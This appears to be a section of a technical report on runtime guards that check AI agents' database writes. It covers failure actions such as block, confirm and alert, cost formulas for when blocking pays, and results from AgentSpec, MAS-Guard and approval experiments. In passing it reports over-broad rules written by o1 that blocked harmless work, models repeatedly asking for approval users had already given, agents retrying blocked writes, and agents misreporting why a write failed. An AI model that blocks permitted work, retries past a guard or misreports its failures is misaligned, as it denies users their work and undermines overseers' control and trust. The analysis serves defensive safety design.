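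The same issue arises when a guard refuses to assign Dr Okafor a sixth advisee. A benchmark that assumes the cap of five is correct would count the refusal as a success, even if the department had agreed to an exception. Such a benchmark can show where a guard misapplies a rule, but identifying a flaw in the rule itself requires a judge who can consider information outside it.

For the advisor cap, that judge would probably be someone in the department responsible for the rule, not the guard's developer or the person whose request it blocked. They could review a random sample of blocked writes along with the facts the database lacked. Ideally the sample would also include allowed writes, all unlabeled, so that the guard's decisions didn't influence the reviewer.

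Reviewers also make mistakes, which limits how small a wrongful-block rate they can measure. In AgentBoundary, annotators who independently labeled the same families agreed in 92.2% to 99.5% of comparisons. Suppose a reviewer checks 100,000 writes, of which 10,000 deserved to be blocked. The guard blocks all 10,000, and it also wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of the 90,000 legitimate writes, or 90 in total. If the reviewer mistakes 1% of the justified blocks for wrongful ones, the report will include about 100 false wrongful blocks, which is more than the actual number.

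## Choosing how strongly to enforce each constraint

A guard's strength depends on three choices: the condition it checks, the enforcement point where it checks, and the failure action it takes when the check fails. A designer can change each one independently.

For the advisor cap, the condition could be the exact limit of five advisees or a broad rule that no agent may change an advisor. Broad conditions are easier to write and stop more violations, but they also block more legitimate work. For example, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules for a household robot. The model turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. The researchers' own rule stopped the robot only if it was about to pour onto something that should stay dry, and it covered 96 hazardous scenarios.

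The point at which a constraint is enforced limits how the system can respond to a violation, because a guard that runs after commit can no longer block the write or hold it for human review.

Kalumin and Deshpande propose a constraint governor, a database component that would keep track of all constraints and select a mechanism, an enforcement point, a failure action and the feedback to the writer for each one. They built and tested constraint indexes, one mechanism the governor could use, but not the governor itself, so whether it would choose well is untested.

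### What guards do after a failed check

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard from Oracle for systems with one or more agents. The table compares its failure actions with those of AgentSpec and the proposed governor.

| Effect on the write | AgentSpec | MAS-Guard | Constraint governor (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead, with a record or warning | – | Allow, in shadow mode | Alert only |
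| Prompts the model to reconsider | LLM self-examination | Reflect | – |
| Waits for a person | User inspection | Confirm | – |
| Gives way to a preset action | Invoke action | – | – |
| Stays isolated from other data | – | – | Quarantine |
| Does not happen | Stop, which ends the run | Block | Abort |

In MAS-Guard, several checks can examine the same step, and the strictest verdict applies. The verdicts, from strictest to most lenient, are block, confirm, reflect and allow. This rule is predictable and needs no further model to settle disagreements, but false alarms from the individual checks add up. Kachuee and colleagues tuned their model-based checks to flag at most 1% of harmless cases in development data. If a legitimate request must pass three such checks with independent errors, the chance that at least one flags it is up to 3%.

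MAS-Guard also lets a step through if the checks don't finish by an optional deadline. LeanGuard instead blocks any call it cannot evaluate, which seems the better default for irreversible writes.

Across six benchmarks and three agent models, MAS-Guard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 27.1–30.9% to 4.2–8.8%. Success on ordinary tasks fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The developers ran these tests themselves and did not report the effect of each failure action separately. They also did not simulate a user who could approve actions, so a "confirm" verdict withheld the action.

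The AgentSpec tests give some idea of what individual failure actions do, though they covered code, robots and driving rather than databases. Rules that stopped the robot reduced hazardous tasks to zero in all ten categories, but also reduced the share of safe tasks completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the driving tests, a hand-written rule adjusted the car's following and stopping distances when another vehicle came close, while a rule written by o1 made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five meters. Both rules prevented the collisions in the test scenarios, so the harsher action made the car no safer there.

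For code, the rules flagged 333 programs for human inspection. The researchers did the inspecting themselves and let 58 programs (17%) run as harmless. All 58 came from 4 of the 25 risk categories, and the researchers approved every flagged program in those four. Dropping four rules and blocking every program flagged by the rest would have produced the same result without inspection. Real traffic would probably be more mixed, since each test category contained variations on one kind of request.

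The Data Flow Control experiment is still the most direct comparison. Agents in it completed far more tasks when a block came with a specific explanation than when it ended the run.

### When blocking pays

Whether a guard should block at all depends on how often it is right and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a share p of an agent's writes would break a constraint. The guard blocks a share d of those writes, and it also blocks a share f of the legitimate ones. An unsafe write does harm V and a wrongful block costs B, both in the same unit, such as dollars or minutes of staff time. Averaged over all writes, blocking prevents harm of p·d·V per write and costs (1 − p)·f·B. It pays when:

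```
p·d·V > (1 − p)·f·B

or equivalently

V / B > (1 − p)·f / (p·d)
```

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real system. An agent makes 10,000 writes, with p = 0.5%, d = 95% and f = 3%:

| Type of write | Total | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would break the constraint | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Legitimate | 9,950 | 298.5 | 9,651.5 |

Blocking is worthwhile if 47.5 × V is greater than 298.5 × B, so V must be more than about 6.3 times B. This guard blocks 95% of violations and allows 97% of legitimate writes, but 86% of its blocks are wrongful because violations are so rare. Catching every violation would lower the threshold only to 6.0, while halving the wrongful-block rate would lower it to 3.1. A developer with limited time should therefore focus on reducing wrongful blocks.

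Suppose the registrar loses ten minutes to a wrongful block, while the department spends half an hour rearranging when an instructor has a sixth advisee. V is then three times B, so this guard should raise an alert instead of blocking. An exact check of a correct constraint has f = 0, so, ignoring the check's overhead, blocking is worthwhile for any positive V.

The rule compares blocking with doing nothing, and it treats all unsafe writes as equally harmful. It also assumes that a blocked violation stays blocked, although some agents in the ShiftGuard tests tried again.

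V and B are hard to estimate. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that companies tend to underestimate the harm from unauthorized actions, because users notice an unnecessary interruption immediately, while the damage from an unauthorized action may appear much later and be blamed on something else. Companies can also make the opposite mistake, because wrongful blocks go uncounted when an agent misreports why a write failed.

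### Reversible writes and attackers

Reversibility mainly changes V. If someone can restore a wrong email address in a minute, V is little more than that minute plus any misdirected messages, and an alert may be enough. A deleted production database can threaten the whole business. Making a write reversible can therefore replace a stronger guard. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before it deletes a volume. This delay lowers V for every mistaken deletion, including those that no rule anticipated, and nobody has to tell legitimate deletions from mistaken ones.

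B also depends on what the agent can do after a block. It is small if the application can retry, as it can when PostgreSQL aborts a Serializable transaction, and far larger if the block ends a long task or leaves a customer without a refund.

For very harmful operations, the best guard may be a complete ban (d = 1 and f = 1). If 0.5% of writes are violations, a ban is better than no guard when V exceeds 199 times B. Compared with the guard in the example, however, a ban would prevent only 2.5 more violations and block 9,651.5 more legitimate writes, so it is the better choice only if V exceeds about 3,860 times B. A ban on deleting storage volumes might meet that standard, but a ban on assigning advisors would not.

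Attackers change the answer by raising p. This table keeps the illustrative d = 95% and f = 3%:

| Share of writes that would break the constraint | Blocking pays if V exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31.5 × B |
| 0.5% | 6.3 × B |
| 5% | 0.6 × B |
| 30% | 0.07 × B |

The 30% in the last row is close to the success rate of attacks on the unguarded agents in the MAS-Guard tests. Every run in those tests contained an attack, so 30% applies to an agent under attack, not to ordinary traffic. An attacker will also look for writes that the guard misses, which is partly why Kachuee and colleagues withhold the exact prompts of their checks. Even if d fell to 50%, blocking at p = 30% would be worthwhile once V exceeded 0.14 times B.

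A company rarely knows when an attack is under way, and over a year p may still average 0.5%. It could use a stronger failure action only where attackers can supply data. For example, a guard could block a doubtful payment if the account number came from an email, but just raise an alert if it came from the company's own records.

### Provisional enforcement and promotion

The constraint governor would let the failure action change as evidence about a constraint accumulates. A candidate constraint may come from a schema declaration or from a program that looks for patterns in application code, queries or existing data. The patterns such a program finds may be coincidental. For example, if no instructor has ever had more than five advisees, it might propose a cap of five even though the university has no such policy.

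The governor would therefore begin with provisional enforcement, checking the candidate constraint on live traffic and raising alerts without blocking anything. If the evidence supported the constraint, the governor would start blocking writes that violate it, and could later demote or drop it. Kalumin and Deshpande also suggest enforcing a constraint strictly on one branch of the data and provisionally on another. One reason they mention for weaker enforcement is that a constraint may be wrong. Another is contention, because some constraints would make many writers wait for each other.

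They leave open how to judge the evidence for promotion, but the cost rule suggests a way. During the provisional period, a reviewer decides which of the flagged writes were legitimate. The number of wrongful alerts for each justified one is (1 − p)·f / (p·d), which is the threshold that V/B has to exceed. The reviewer can calculate this ratio from the alert counts without estimating p, d or f. In the example, the guard would raise 346 alerts, with about 6.3 wrongful alerts for each justified one, so the governor should promote the constraint only if an unsafe write is more than about 6.3 times as costly as a wrongful block.

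A sample of the alerts may be enough. If a reviewer examined 100 alerts and found 14 justified, the 95% interval for the ratio of unjustified to justified alerts would run from about 3.5 to 11. That would be precise enough to make the choice if V were 50 times B, but not if V were 6 times B, because 6 lies inside the interval.

Under provisional enforcement, all 50 violations in the example take effect while the evidence accumulates. For an irreversible write, it would be safer to block or ask a person at first and relax the guard later. The evidence can also become outdated after promotion, since agents retry blocked writes and attackers adapt to the blocking.

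A guard can also block repairs to data that already violates a constraint. Suppose instructor 7 has seven advisees when the governor promotes the cap. Moving one student elsewhere leaves her with six, which is still over the cap, so a guard that requires the resulting data to satisfy the cap would block the move. To allow it, the guard would have to accept changes that reduce a violation without ending it. Kalumin and Deshpande list the treatment of existing violations as another open question.

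Their prototype cannot yet support provisional enforcement either, because its index for unique IDs has room for only one person per ID, and a monitor that lets duplicates through has to record them all. MAS-Guard has a comparable shadow mode, which logs each decision without applying it, but its published tests used only the enforcing mode.

### Asking a person

A confirmation step can greatly reduce the cost of a false alarm because the legitimate write still goes through. Let C be the cost of interrupting someone, and r the share of flagged violations that the person refuses. If the person approves every legitimate write, asking is better than doing nothing when:

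```
p·d·r·V > (p·d + (1 − p)·f)·C
```

With the same illustrative numbers, the guard asks 346 times per 10,000 writes. Suppose each question costs a twentieth of a wrongful block. If the person catches every violation, asking pays once V exceeds 0.36 times B, compared with 6.3 for blocking. The result depends heavily on how carefully the person reads:

| Violations the person refuses | Asking beats doing nothing if V exceeds | Blocking beats asking if V exceeds |
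|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 × B | Never |
| 90% | 0.40 × B | 59 × B |
| 50% | 0.73 × B | 11.8 × B |
| 10% | 3.6 × B | 6.6 × B |

If the approver is careless, asking for approval is the best choice in only a narrow range of cases. Frequent prompts from the guard may encourage carelessness and so reduce r, because in this example someone who approved every request without reading it would be right six times out of seven. This is the main objection to relying on prompts.

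Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue for pausing an agent before it makes a commitment that the user has not clearly approved. They try to keep the prompts few and worth reading. The company, not the model, decides in advance which operations need approval. A separate model then checks whether the user has already approved this particular action, and the agent asks only if they have not. The request should state exactly what the agent is about to change, because people tend to click through a vague "Are you sure?". The company can set how explicit an approval must be, accepting more interruptions where mistakes would do more harm.

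They tested this with seven models on 144 simulated tasks in human resources and server administration. The agent should have stopped in 120 of them, for example because nobody had authorized a bonus. In the other 24, the user had explicitly approved the action. The table shows four of the models under three conditions: no safety instructions, a prompt asking for caution, and runtime checks.

| Model | Hazardous tasks stopped: no instructions / prompt / checks | Approved tasks completed, out of 24: no instructions / prompt / checks |
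|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 83.3% / 90.0% | 19 / 1 / 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 75.8% / 90.0% | 7 / 2 / 19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 77.5% / 90.0% | 17 / 19 / 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 63.3% / 87.5% | 22 / 20 / 18 |

With only the prompt, GPT-4o and Claude kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The runtime checks appear to have solved this problem, but the agents with the checks also had an instruction not to ask again after a user had approved an action. That alone might explain much of the improvement, and nobody tested the instruction without the checks. The sample of 24 approved tasks is also small, and the tasks are apparently paraphrases of only four originals.

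The claim that companies can tune the check is plausible but untested, since the experiment used only one setting. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that the guard see only the user's latest message, so that malicious text elsewhere in the conversation cannot influence it. However, the guard they tested received the whole conversation. It may have needed the earlier messages, because a reply like "Yes, go ahead" does not identify what the user approved.

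These results show whether an agent stops at the right moments, but not whether people read what they approve, so they can't settle the dispute about frequent prompts. Scripted messages stood in for the user's approval, MAS-Guard's tests included no approvals, and AgentSpec's inspectors were researchers who examined each program closely. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on automation, which found that people who stop taking part in a process lose the skill and attention needed to catch its errors. This is a reason to keep people involved, but someone who only clicks "approve" all day may lose the same skill and attention.

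Confirmation also requires someone to be available. For an agent that works overnight, a request for approval is in effect a block until morning. When the approval arrives, the guard has to check the condition again.

A company that relies on confirmation could measure its own r by occasionally inserting a test request that the approver should refuse, with the write disabled. If approvers approve most of these requests, the company should either ask for confirmation less often or block the operation.
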